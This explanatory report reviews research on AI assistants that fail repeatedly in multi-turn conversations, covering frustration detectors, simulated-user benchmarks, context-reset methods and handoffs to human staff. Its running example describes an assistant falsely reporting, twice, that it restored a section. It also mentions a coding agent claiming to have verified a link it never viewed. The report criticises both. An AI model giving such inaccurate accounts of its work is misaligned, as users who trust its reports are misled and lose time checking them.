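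All the methods struggled with long negotiations over appointment times, in which a calm user may say "no" to one slot after another. The language models also did poorly on conversations of up to three turns, which gave them little context. The human annotators found the task hard too, with agreement of 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the better detectors may not mean much.

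A detector's precision also depends on how common frustration is. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 users are frustrated. GPT-4o without examples would catch 48 of them but also flag about 160 calm users, since it wrongly flagged 17% of calm conversations in the test. Its precision would fall from 74% to about 23%. With two examples, it would catch 33 frustrated users and flag about 30 calm ones. Which version is better depends on what the company does with flagged conversations.

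None of these detectors measures whether the assistant failed. In this system, people were often frustrated because no suitable appointment was available, and no reply could have changed that.

### The swear-word pattern in Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Kim (2026), an independent developer, found that the program checked users' messages against a fixed list of words and phrases. The list included "wtf", "ffs", "horrible", "awful", "so frustrating" and "this sucks", along with stronger swearing.

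Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that Claude Code appears to log that the user expressed negativity. Kim told the magazine that the signal doesn't change the model's replies and is a "product health metric" that shows whether frustration rises or falls between releases. Anthropic didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment, but Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language* quotes a public reply from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Cherny called the pattern "one of the signals" of whether people are having a good experience and said the team displays it on a dashboard.

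The pattern makes obvious mistakes. "This error message is awful, please rewrite it" would match, though the user may be calm. "This is really frustrating" would not match, because the list includes "frustrating" only in the phrase "so frustrating". But a word list costs almost nothing to run, while checking every message with a language model would, as Kim points out, be expensive at Claude Code's scale.

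A detector that misses most frustrated sessions can still reveal a trend. Suppose 10% of sessions involve frustration and the detector catches one in twenty of them, giving a measured rate of 0.5%. If a bad release raises frustration to 15% of sessions, the measured rate will rise to 0.75%. With enough sessions, the company would notice the increase. This works only if the detector keeps catching the same share of frustrated sessions. If many new users join who rarely swear, the measured rate will fall even if they are just as frustrated as everyone else.

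Users may object to the logging even if it's accurate. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Scientific American that how a company uses such a signal is a separate question from how the company detects it. A signal collected for one purpose can end up in other parts of a product without users expecting or agreeing to it.

### Counting failures

Failures are easy to count when the software can detect whether a step worked. For example, Kim quotes a developer's comment from March 2026 in the leaked code about compaction, the step that replaces old turns with a summary. Compaction had failed at least 50 times in a row in 1,279 sessions, and 3,272 times in one session. The fix was a counter that disables compaction for the rest of the session after three consecutive failures.

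Ordinary replies are harder to assess, because someone has to judge whether each one did what the user wanted. In *Invisible Failures*, Potts and Sudhof used language models to make this judgment and found some failure in 63% of the conversations. There were 79% of failures overall that users didn't mention, compared with 50% in conversations with more than one turn. Much of that difference is expected, since someone who sends a single message has no later message in which to complain.

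The 63% failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. An earlier version of the paper drew a different sample from the same logs, counted only conversations that missed the user's goal, and found a failure rate of 18%. The share of failures that users didn't mention barely changed, at 78%, so that finding is more robust than the overall failure rate.

Complaint counts are also misleading when some kinds of user complain more readily than others. The rates Potts and Sudhof found in their study of skill imply visible failures in about 38% of the most skilled users' conversations and 3% of the least skilled users'. A count of complaints would make the assistant look about thirteen times worse for the most skilled users than for the least skilled, when its failure rate was less than three times as high. The share of the least skilled users was also growing over the period, which would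 reduce complaints even if the assistant did not improve.

The "death spiral" label comes closest to counting loops. The annotating model's instructions describe a "repetitive loop" in which the assistant keeps producing similar output "without incorporating the feedback". They also tell it to look for rising frustration, so the label mixes the user's mood with the assistant's failure.

Potts and Sudhof describe death spirals as infrequent, and their checks of the labelling suggest a rate of roughly 1% to 6% of the conversations checked. Separate sets of labels agreed 98% to 99% of the time on whether a conversation was a death spiral, but scored only 0.68 to 0.80 on a scale that corrects for chance. Both results can hold only if the label is rare.

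That is probably an undercount of loops. Under the labelling rules, a conversation in which the user reacted to every failure can only be labelled a visible failure, not a death spiral. The example session would qualify as a death spiral only because the user never noticed the change to "organization" in turn 3. If she had noticed it, the session would not have been counted, even though it would have been a clearer case of a loop.

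The logs are also old, running from April 2023 to May 2024, when ChatGPT used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To see what had changed, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-turn requests from the logs and had four newer models answer them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate was 41.7% for the original replies and under 10% for the newer models. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that is nearly guaranteed when the user sends only one message.

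Some problems became more common. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newer models, gave users more than they asked for in 27.9% of its replies, up from 17.2% of the original replies. Such additions can start a loop. But the update can't show whether loops have become rarer, because it looks only at single turns and a loop takes several.

### A simulated user with limited patience

Logs can't show how a new assistant would handle an old conversation, so many researchers test assistants with simulated users. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvolIF, a benchmark in which the simulated user leaves after too many failures.

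A program first chooses the simulated user's request for each turn. The request can continue a topic, start a new one or return to an old one, and it can add, change or remove rules, such as "include exactly three bullet points". A language model then words the request in the style of a particular person. The benchmark has 150 such dialogues, each of which can continue for as long as the assistant does well.

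The user starts with a patience of 3. Each failed turn lowers it by 1, any successful turn restores it to 3, and the dialogue ends when it reaches 0.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Patience afterwards | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The assistant in the example session failed in each of its first three turns, so this simulated user would have left before typing "JUST PUT IT BACK".

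Of the ten models tested, GPT-5 lasted longest, with an average of 19.3 turns, 14.1 of them fully successful. Mistral Large 3 lasted 7.9 turns. Jia and colleagues also measured recovery, the share of failed turns that were followed by a successful one. Recovery was below 30% for every model. For GPT-5 it was 29%, although the model succeeded in 73% of its turns overall. Part of that gap arises because the researchers averaged recovery across dialogues, so a dialogue that ends after three immediate failures, with a recovery rate of zero, counts as much as a long one.

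The length of the dialogues is better evidence that failures came in clusters. GPT-5 lasted 19 turns, but an assistant with a constant 27% chance of failing on each turn would last about 68 turns on average before failing three times in a row, or about 36 if the test stopped at turn 50.

That looks like compounding, but the difficulty effect could also explain it. A rule stays in force until the program changes or removes it, or moves to another topic, so an assistant that can't hit an exact length, for example, may fail for several turns because of that one rule. The simulated user also never complains. The program chooses the next request regardless of whether the last reply was right, so "recovery" means success on a new request, not a successful correction.

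The patience counter is a rough model of a person. Jia and colleagues set the starting patience at 3 because it was practical, and they note that researchers haven't agreed on a value. Lowering it to 1 cut GPT-5's accumulated accuracy score from 17.1 to 7.0 and narrowed its lead over the weaker models.

The assumption that one success fully restores a user's patience is less realistic. In customer service, Maxham and Netemeyer found that a good recovery after one failure could leave people more satisfied than they were before it, but not after two failures. A real user who has just had two failures probably isn't back to full patience after one good reply. Some people also leave after the first failure, while others correct the assistant ten times.

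### Counting the user's corrections

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) measures how much correction a coding agent needs. It turns 109 recorded sessions, 48 of them from SWE-chat, into tasks. After each of the agent's turns, a simulated user decides whether to speak, based on what the agent has done and what the real user wanted. The simulated user stays silent by default, but it may ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or ask the agent to check something.

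A language model then labels each of the simulated user's messages. A correction says that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track. A nudge only implies doubt, as in "Are you sure that covers every case?" The score is

User Correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges.

For example, two corrections and three nudges give a score of 2.6. New requests and neutral questions add nothing to the score. This avoids a problem with SWE-chat's pushback label, where a change of mind could count as a correction.

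Among seven models, the average number of corrections per task ranged from 1.38 for Claude Opus 4.8, which had the highest success rate (63% of runs), to 2.17 for MiniMax-2.7, which had the lowest (40%). Corrections and success rate were very strongly negatively correlated (−0.92). Some correlation was inevitable, because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct and is also more likely to finish with faulty code.

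The score doesn't show whether a correction worked. The user in the example session made three corrections about section 3, for a score of 3. If she had instead pointed out three unrelated mistakes and the assistant had fixed each one immediately, the score would also have been 3. To find loops, Wu and colleagues would need to record what each correction was about and whether the user had to repeat it.

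### Circular conversations in DIAL

*DIAL* describes a simulator for testing Ash, a mental health chatbot, and has categories specifically for user frustration. Published examples include circular conversations, repetitive questions, and ignored requests to end the session.

The first two categories overlap, but only one depends on the user's mood. A conversation counts as circular if the chatbot keeps returning to the same points without making progress and the user shows clear signs of frustration. A repetitive question counts whenever the chatbot repeats itself almost word for word without good reason, however the user responds. Both categories might therefore miss a conversation that goes in circles if the user stays patient and the chatbot varies its wording.

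Language models also have trouble spotting gradual loops. In 100 real sessions, GPT-5 missed 14% of the problems that a human reviewer found, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 43%. The missed problems tended to be subtle and develop over many turns, such as conversations that gradually become circular. GPT-5 found more partly because it flagged more, and the reviewer agreed with only 45% of its flags, compared with 64% of Claude's.

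### How simulated users differ from people

A language model told to play a user tends to be too agreeable. In *DIAL*, GPT-4o almost never became aggressive towards the chatbot, and none of the untrained simulators disagreed with the chatbot or lost interest as often as real users did. Tests with such simulators can miss loops, because a simulated user who believes the assistant's false claim that it restored section 3 won't send a second correction.

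The researchers trained a user simulator on real conversations and a second model to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. They then retrained the simulator to prefer messages that the second model classified as real. After two rounds, the simulator's failure rates for 14 chatbots had a correlation of 0.82 with the rates among real users, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o.

Even trained simulators can mispredict the effect of a particular change to a chatbot. The researchers used an earlier version of their simulator to test modified versions of three chatbots. In those tests, failures rose by a statistically significant amount for all three. With real users, the rise was significant for only one, and the failure rate of another fell slightly, from 1.54% to 1.42% of messages.

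The simulated users in SWE-Together were harder to spot. When people saw a real session beside a simulated one, they mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a convincing message may come at the wrong time or leave something out. The simulator repeated only about 71% to 74% of what the original users had asked for. It also can't interrupt the agent or edit files, which a frustrated developer might do.

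Some of the difference comes from having nothing at stake, which also affects people in laboratory studies. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues compared their conversations from real users with a public collection in which paid participants acted out tasks. The participants tolerated more mistakes and almost never asked for a human, whereas real users often did. A simulated user has even less at stake, because no real appointment or report depends on the conversation.

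### Testing for compounding with a copied conversation

To test for compounding, an experimenter can copy a conversation just after a failed correction and remove the failure from one copy. Li and colleagues did something similar when they replaced an assistant's earlier replies with neutral ones, but few of their conversations contained a correction.

In the example session, the experimenter would make two copies of the conversation after turn 2. The first keeps turn 2, which contains the user's correction and the assistant's false claim to have restored section 3. The second ends after turn 1. The experimenter then adds the same request to both: "Replace section 3 with the text from my first message, and keep your edits to the other sections." The request has to make sense in both copies, so it can't be "Section 3 is still wrong", because the second copy contains no earlier complaint.

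The experimenter sends the request 200 times to each copy, starting afresh each time, because a model's replies vary. A program checks whether section 3 matches the original and whether the other edits are still there. Suppose the assistant fails 60 times with turn 2 in the context (30%) and 40 times without it (20%). The difference is 10 percentage points, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 200) = 0.084,

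or 8.4 points. The true difference is therefore probably between 1.6 and 18.4 points. That is evidence of compounding in this conversation, although the effect could be small or large. The table shows how the margin depends on the number of replies, if the failure rates stay the same.

| Replies from each copy | Difference | Margin of error | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 points | ±16.9 | −6.9 to 26.9 |
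| 200 | 10 points | ±8.4 | 1.6 to 18.4 |
| 800 | 10 points | ±4.2 | 5.8 to 14.2 |

Detecting a small effect takes far more replies. The experimenter would need about 2,900 replies from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 23%.

More replies from one conversation can't show whether other conversations would behave the same way. To find out, the experimenter has to repeat the test on many conversations and base the margin of error on how much the differences vary between them. Suppose the average rise across 40 conversations is 6 points, with a standard deviation of 20. The margin is then 1.96 × 20 ÷ √40 = 6.2 points, so there might be no effect, even with thousands of replies. With 100 conversations and the same average and standard deviation, the margin would be 3.9 points, and the rise would be clearly above zero.

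Both copies contain the same task, so the task's difficulty can't explain the difference between them. But along with the failure, removing turn 2 takes out the user's correction, which may have contained useful information, and shortens the context. A third copy would help if it kept the correction and followed it with a reply of similar length that restored section 3. The next request would then have to be about something else, such as a spelling mistake in section 5, because section 3 would already be right.

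When an agent edits files, deleting a failed turn from the conversation doesn't undo the agent's changes to the file. If both copies start with the damaged file, the test measures only the effect of the conversation. If the experimenter restores the file in the second copy, the result also includes the harm done by the damaged file.

The test's largest omission is how the user reacts to a failure. Both copies receive the same calm, specific request, so the test measures only whether a failure in the context makes the next failure more likely. A real user might have typed "JUST PUT IT BACK" after the failure in turn 2 and a clearer message without that failure, or the other way round. To include that effect, the experimenter would have to collect messages that people wrote after failed and successful corrections.

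The failure rate also does not measure the user's time. Even if the assistant fails equally often in both copies, the user in the first copy has had to read, check and reject one more bad reply.

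## Recovering within the conversation

After a failed correction, the context contains wrong drafts that can cause further errors. The user can restate what she wants, which leaves those drafts in place, or she can remove them. Software can do either automatically, and it can also make the assistant ask questions or check its work. Most tests of these remedies use short tasks with one right answer, not documents that a user wants to keep.

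### Restating the request

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of repeating the instructions they had split into pieces. In the snowball version, the simulated user repeated all the earlier pieces whenever it added a new one. In the recap version, the conversation ran as before, and then one extra message told the assistant that its answers had been wrong, listed every piece and asked it to try again. The table shows average scores on four tasks.

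| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Snowball | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Recap | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Recap recovered about half of what GPT-4o had lost, and snowball about a fifth. Recap's gain is slightly overstated, because the extra message gives the assistant another attempt and only the best attempt counts. Laban and colleagues consider recap unrealistic for software, because software can't identify the last message in advance. But a user who is stuck can send a recap whenever she likes.

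GPT-4o scored 14 points lower after the recap message than after the single message with all the pieces, although both contained the same information. The earlier conversation is the most likely cause. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested six models on questions about videos. Adding a final recap raised scores by 1.6 to 11.7 points, and removing the model's earlier replies raised them by 2.4 to 12.1 points.

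Telling a model to ignore an error seems to be a weak remedy. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested seven open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, giving 14 combinations, and had a scripted user insist on a wrong answer over several turns. A combination counted as recovered only if the model's answers returned almost exactly to what they would have been without the pressure. Only two or three of the 14 recovered when the user admitted the mistake, when a system message told the model to disregard it, or when the model had to verify its answer. All 14 recovered when Shnaidman deleted the exchange. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the error came from the user, so the result may not hold for a large model misled by its own drafts.

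### Starting again with one complete message

Laban and colleagues advise users to open a new conversation when the old one has gone wrong. They suggest first asking the assistant to consolidate everything the user has told it, then pasting the result into the new chat.

The consolidation step can carry over the old error. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tests a system called AC3, in which a separate model reads only the user's messages and lists the user's requirements before the assistant replies. When the researchers let that model read the assistant's replies too, the final answers got much worse.

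| Correct final answers | Maths | Code | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list of requirements | 60% | 16% | 4% |
| List made from the user's messages | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| List made from the whole conversation | 40% | 11% | 8% |

These are single runs on roughly 20 problems per task, but the drop is large, and telling the model to consider only what the user had said did not eliminate it. A user who wants to start again is therefore better off writing the new request herself, or pasting only her own messages and asking for a summary of those. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that restarting from an inaccurate summary gives "a cleaner version of the same error".

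A restart also loses anything that exists only in the old conversation. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) describes an invented user who is choosing a laptop, rejects one model and ends by asking "Which is better?" A shortened history may keep the budget and the rejected model but lose how the user reacted to each suggestion. Huang and colleagues found that in real chats, keeping only the latest exchange often worked as well as keeping everything, but deleting the whole history made answers substantially worse.

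An agent that uses tools can fail completely if its own messages are removed from the conversation history. The AC3 researchers tested agents that diagnose customers' phone problems. Three models scored between 68% and 79% with the full history, but every model scored zero when all the agent's messages were removed. Those messages contained the test results, so without them the agent kept repeating the same checks until it ran out of steps.

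If the user in the example session pasted the original report into a new chat, she would lose her edits to the other five sections and have to check a whole new set. She could instead paste in the five edited sections with the original section 3, but by then she would have fixed the problem herself.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

Removing only the harmful part would avoid this loss. The AC3 researchers took 111 passages from the assistant's replies in 30 conversations and removed them one at a time. The average removal made almost no difference, but 16 removals raised or lowered accuracy by at least 25 points, compared with about nine expected by chance. So a few passages seem to matter a great deal, as Li and colleagues also found for whole replies, but they are hard to find.

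Morosini and colleagues developed Loci, a method for working out which misunderstanding caused a failure. It treats the conversation as a list of requirements that the assistant has recorded, some of them wrongly. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci goes through every other possible answer and determines which recorded requirements would have to be wrong for the user to have wanted that answer.

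Suppose a user booking a flight says "not before 6 p.m.", but the assistant records "before 6 p.m.", along with "direct" and "under £200". She rejects the flight it proposes. Four other flights are available, each equally likely to be the one she wants before her requirements are considered, and each recorded requirement has a 90% chance of being right. In a simple version of the calculation, a flight's weight is the product of 0.9 for each requirement it meets and 0.1 for each one it breaks.

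| Flight | Before 6 p.m. | Direct | Under £200 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | 0.081 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | 0.081 |
| C | No | Yes | No | 0.009 |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | 0.081 |

The probability that a requirement is wrong is the combined weight of the flights that break it, divided by the total weight (0.252). This gives (0.081 + 0.081 + 0.009) ÷ 0.252, or 68%, for the departure time, 32% for "direct" and 4% for the price. The percentages add up to more than 100 because flight C breaks two requirements.

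Loci then acts on the most suspect requirement. If the probability is high, Loci drops the requirement without asking. If the probability is moderate, Loci asks the user to confirm, and if it is low, the conversation continues unchanged.

Morosini and colleagues counted how many questions, checks and wrong proposals it took to reach the right answer after a failure. They used conversations about bookings and guessing games in which the assistant asks yes-or-no questions to identify something. They planted the misunderstandings in some tests and relied on the model's own in others.

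| Average extra interactions | Loci | Checking the latest requirement first | Restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game, planted errors | 10.0 | 13.8 | 63.8 |
| Bird species, planted errors | 20.5 | 25.8 | 428.4 |
| Guessing game, model's own errors | 8.1 | 20.2 | 41.8 |
| Bookings, planted errors | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

Restarting did badly in the guessing games partly because it kept only the knowledge that the last guess was wrong. With planted errors, each new attempt could also go wrong in the same way. In the booking test, one question was enough to recover a lost detail, so restarting did little harm. Dropping the suspect requirement without asking worked even better there than Loci's mixed approach.

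Llama 3.1 8B was bad at predicting which of the requirements it had recorded would need repair. Checking them in the order it ranked them took far longer than using Loci's ranking, which cut the number of interactions by 41%. This small model also simulated the user, so a stronger one might do better.

Loci needs a complete list of possible answers, a user who confirms requirements accurately, and a goal that stays the same. If the user changes her mind, her rejection looks like evidence of a misunderstanding. Nobody could list every acceptable version of a six-section report, so the method wouldn't work directly in the example session.

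But the user in that session already knows where the fault is. Many chat products let her edit an earlier message, which discards everything after it. She could change her turn 2 message to "Replace section 3 with the text from my first message, and leave the other sections as they are." That would keep the good edits from turn 1 and remove both failed repairs from the context.

### Automatic resets and summaries

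Software could do this without waiting for the user, if it had a reliable signal that the conversation was going wrong. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, use the model's uncertainty about its next word. They measure it with entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Entropy is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. ERGO averages it over each reply. If the average rises sharply from one reply to the next, the model rewrites all the user's messages as a single request and answers it in a fresh context, and the conversation continues from there.

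On five tasks with split instructions, GPT-4o scored 75.6 with ERGO and 51.4 without it. The resets can't explain the whole gain. GPT-4o triggered about one reset for every 51 pieces of instruction, and a task had about six pieces, so at most 12% of conversations included a reset. Even if each reset had raised a score from 0 to 100, the average would have risen by only 12 points. Khalid and colleagues took the score without ERGO from the earlier study by Laban and colleagues, and other differences between the experiments may explain the rest.

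Their comparison of different triggers is more convincing. With Llama 3.1 8B, resets triggered by uncertainty helped more than those at random or fixed intervals. The AC3 paper reran ERGO with GPT-5-mini, on problems the model often failed in conversation, and compared ERGO with AC3. When AC3 finds a fault in the assistant's work, it replaces the conversation with the list of requirements and a note of the work it judges correct.

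| Correct final answers | Maths | Code | Database queries | Calls to other software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 60% | 16% | 4% | 35% |
| ERGO | 80% | 44% | 12% | 44–52% |
| AC3 | 80% | 64% | 39% | 61% |
| All assistant replies removed | 85% | 74% | 32% | 83% |

Both systems helped, but deleting the assistant's replies usually worked better. These tasks favour deletion because the user's messages contain everything the model needs. With the phone-support agents, deletion scored zero and AC3 scored 7 to 12 points below the full history. In real chats, one model used as a judge rated AC3's replies above those written without the old replies, but three others rated them below.

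An ordinary summary doesn't have the same effect. On 107 database problems that the researchers hadn't selected for difficulty, GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.1% with the full conversation and 75.7% with a version of AC3. With faithful summaries it scored 53.3% or lower, even when the summaries used more computing power than AC3. None of the 340 summaries pointed out an error by the assistant, so the wrong reasoning carried over into the new context.

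Summaries can also omit a user's correction. In *TPBench* (2026), deleting the turn in which a user updated a detail lowered accuracy by 16 points on one set of dialogues and 41 on another, compared with deleting an irrelevant turn. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) describes how a model's own summaries can preserve outdated dates or budgets that later conflict with the current ones. It also found that good earlier replies can help by restating requirements that a model might otherwise overlook.

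Uncertainty is probably a poor signal for the failures in the example session, because a model can be confident when it writes that it has restored section 3. A second complaint about the same section would be a more direct trigger, but none of these studies tests it.

### Asking before acting

An assistant can prevent some misunderstandings by asking first, but giving it permission to ask isn't enough. Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification, and its average score with split instructions rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. Its score rose almost seven points on Python functions but fell six on calls to other software.

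Training may do more, because developers can reward a model for how the whole conversation turns out instead of for its next reply. But as Morosini and colleagues point out, a model that asks good questions still needs a way to recover from the misunderstandings that remain.

The choice of question matters too. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) describes a method for choosing the question expected to most reduce the entropy over what the user might want. Suppose "JUST PUT IT BACK" means section 3 with probability 0.6, the whole report with probability 0.3 and the previous draft with probability 0.1. The entropy is about 1.30 bits. Asking "Do you mean only section 3?" would remove 0.97 bits on average, while asking "Do you mean the previous draft?" would remove 0.47.

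Even the better question requires another exchange, and in turns 2 and 3 it would have been pointless because the user had already said which section was wrong. In turn 4, the assistant could make the change she most likely wants and mention the alternative, since a wrong guess would be easy to undo. An agent should ask first when its action would be hard to undo, such as deleting someone's emails.

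### Checking before reporting

Checking helps more when the assistant compares its work with something other than its own account of that work. In Shnaidman's experiment, asking models to verify their answers rarely led to full recovery. When Shnaidman instead supplied trusted evidence and left the misleading exchange in place, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. The evidence came from the test's own answers, so the gain is closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary check would achieve.

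In the example session, the user's first message is an equally reliable reference because it contains the approved wording. A program can compare that wording with the new section 3 character by character and list the changes in the other sections. If she can read the comparison in half a minute, instead of spending ten minutes checking section 3 herself, a false report adds much less work to later turns, even if she never trusts the assistant again.

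A coding agent can run tests and show the output. It should also say what it didn't test. The agent that listed a link as verified without getting past the login could have said that it had added the link but couldn't view the page. The user would then have known what to check.

A test covers only what someone thought to test, though, and it is unknown how often checks like these would stop a loop.

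### Keeping the user's goals in view

Another approach helps the user notice ignored instructions sooner. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat interface in which a language model extracts the user's goals and judges whether each reply meets, contradicts or ignores them. Coloured markers under the reply show the result. The user can click on a marker to see an explanation and the passages that support the judgement, or view the results for a goal over the whole conversation.

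Twenty people used a chatbot to write a short article for two imaginary bosses with conflicting demands, such as conversational and formal language. Ten used OnGoal, and ten used a plain interface that listed the same six goals but didn't evaluate the replies.

| | Plain interface | OnGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand, out of 5 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Effort of reviewing goals, out of 5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Average time reading, in seconds | 66.5 | 56.8 |
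| Goals met, out of 6 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

Participants found the work easier with OnGoal, but there was no sign that the articles met more of the goals, at least according to OnGoal's own judgements. The difference in reading time could easily be due to chance with so few participants.

Participants rated the accuracy of those judgements at only 2.9 out of 5. They also tended to agree with the markers, and one person changed a "no" to a "yes" after reading an explanation. That helps if the explanation is right, but otherwise the interface has produced another false report. In the example session, a correct red marker beside "leave section 3 unchanged" would have exposed the false claim in turn 2 immediately, but a mistaken green one would have made the claim more believable.

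### A better reply to "JUST PUT IT BACK"

By turn 4, two corrections have failed and the user's message is ambiguous. An assistant that can edit and compare files could write:

> Section 3 was still wrong. I told you twice that I had restored it, and I hadn't. I've now copied it from your first message, and a file comparison found no differences. I didn't change the other five sections, so the edits you asked for are still there. I've saved the previous draft, so you can undo this change. The comparison also showed that I had changed "organisation" to "organization" in section 5. Would you like me to change it back? If you meant the whole report, you can say "everything" and I'll bring back your original.

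The best-supported part is copying section 3 from the user's own message. The experiments with AC3 and with deleted replies both suggest that a model does better when it works from what the user provided, at least when her messages contain what it needs. Copying with a program also avoids the errors a model can introduce when it retypes a long passage.

Shnaidman's results with trusted evidence indirectly support comparing the files, but the comparison helps only if the assistant runs it. A chat assistant without file tools should say that it couldn't compare the versions, or it will be making a third false report.

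The case for making one limited change is weaker, because the document-editing experiments didn't compare a small replacement with a full rewrite. Leaving the spelling alone is also debatable, since the user asked for British spelling at the start. Correcting it would save her a reply, but it would give her one more change to check just after she asked the assistant to put something back.

Admitting the false reports tells the user which earlier statements to disregard. It may not improve the assistant's next answer, since verbal resets did little in Shnaidman's tests, and research on complaints suggests that it won't satisfy her unless section 3 is right. No experiment supports the offer to undo the change. The reply includes it because the assistant may have misread "it", and because saving a draft takes almost no effort. If section 3 is still wrong after this reply, another apology is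 unlikely to help, and the assistant should offer to pass her to a person if one is available.

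## Handing over to a person or ending the conversation

An assistant that keeps failing can pass the conversation to a person, a step known as a handoff. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude rarely have staff to pass it to, so in the example session a handoff would mean that the user sends the report to a colleague or restores section 3 herself. A company's customer-service chatbot usually has staff who can take over, so the company mainly has to decide when to involve them.

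### When to transfer

The clearest trigger for a handover is a customer asking for a person. This requires no guesswork, and the customer may have information the software lacks, for instance that this is her third attempt this week. Some people will ask before the chatbot has had a chance to help, as many callers in the Parloa poll seem to do, but handing them over takes only a little staff time. Customers who never ask are a bigger problem. In Potts and Sudhof's logs, users gave no overt sign of trouble in most failed conversations, so a chatbot that hands over only on request will miss many people who need help.

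Counting failed corrections identifies customers who complain but don't ask for a person. This method is cheap to run and predictable if the software can detect whether two corrections concern the same problem. Someone who points out four different mistakes and gets each one fixed doesn't need a transfer. A fixed limit also applies equally to a wrong delivery date and a wrongly closed bank account, although a second failure matters far more for the bank account.

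Detected frustration is a weaker trigger for a transfer, because detectors that catch most frustrated users also flag many calm ones. A person also may not be able to solve the problem. If a booking system has no suitable slot, for example, a receptionist will see the same openings. A detector is better used to offer a transfer, which a calm customer can decline.

If the chatbot has no authority to complete the task, it should transfer the customer before anything fails. If it can't approve refunds, rewording the request won't help. The employee who takes over also needs the authority to complete the task. In *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a commentary on customer-service chatbots, Brinsa (2026) argues that a refund needs someone who can approve it. If nobody at the company can grant the request, a transfer only delays the refusal.

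### When another attempt costs more than a transfer

Suppose another automated attempt takes the customer *a* minutes and succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, she loses a further *f* minutes finding the error and undoing its effects, and then needs a person anyway. Reaching a person and explaining the problem takes *h* minutes. The expected costs are

transfer now: h

try again first: a + (1 − p)(f + h)

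Transferring is therefore cheaper when p is below

(a + f) ÷ (f + h).

If an attempt takes 2 minutes, a failure adds 8 and a person takes 12, the break-even point is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. The table shows how it changes with the circumstances. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Another attempt | Further cost of a failure | Reaching a person | Transfer if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 2 min | 8 min | 12 min | 50% |
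| A failure does no further harm | 2 min | 0 min | 12 min | 17% |
| A failure damages the customer's account | 2 min | 30 min | 12 min | 76% |
| Long queue for a person | 2 min | 8 min | 60 min | 15% |

A chatbot can reasonably keep trying to answer a question about opening hours when it is unlikely to succeed, but it should stop trying to change a customer's account even when it is more likely than not to succeed.

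The company doesn't know p for any one customer, but it can roughly estimate it from the number of earlier failures. In the invented mix of easy and hard tasks used earlier to illustrate the difficulty effect, the assistant succeeded on 80% of first attempts, 60% of second attempts and 45% of third attempts. With a break-even point of 50%, the chatbot should try twice and transfer the customer if both attempts fail, because the chance of success is below 50% on the third attempt and keeps falling after that.

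No failure in that mix caused another, so a company can set a limit without knowing whether failures compound. If they do, p falls faster and the transfer should come sooner.

A company could test how many failures to allow before a transfer by randomly assigning customers to be transferred after one, two or three, and checking a week later whether each problem was solved. Satisfaction at the end of the chat would be a poorer measure, because a customer may leave happy after being promised a refund that never arrives.

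### What the person needs to receive

Suppose a shop has charged a customer twice for one order, and its chatbot has told her twice that it refunded the second payment. A useful handoff note might read:

> The customer paid £90 twice for one order and wants the second payment back. The chatbot told her on 3 May and 4 May that it had issued a refund. The payment system shows no completed or attempted refund. Refunds above £50 need a supervisor's approval, and nobody has asked for it. She has already sent a bank statement showing both payments. Priya in billing is now responsible for the case and has promised her an answer by noon tomorrow.

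The handover note covers what the customer wants, what the chatbot tried and the actual state of the account. The account's state should come from the payment system, because the chatbot's summary of the conversation may repeat its earlier mistakes. If the note wrongly lists a "refund issued on 3 May", the employee who reads it will probably tell the customer to wait a few days for the money, which would be the customer's third false assurance, this time from a person.

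Without a note, she has to tell the whole story again, which adds another failed remedy to the earlier ones and makes the transfer slower. If a good note cuts the time to reach a person and explain the problem from 12 minutes to 8, the break-even point in the ordinary case rises from 50% to 10 ÷ 16, or about 63%. The second attempt, with its 60% chance of success, is then no longer worth making, and the chatbot should transfer the customer after one failure.

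The note also names the person responsible for the customer's problem. Otherwise the chatbot may only move the customer into another queue, where each employee can assume someone else is dealing with her. Brinsa's site, Chatbots Behaving Badly, has a summary of the same article that raises the questions of who owns the problem once the customer gets past the automation and whether that person can fix it.

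### Abandoned customers who count as successes

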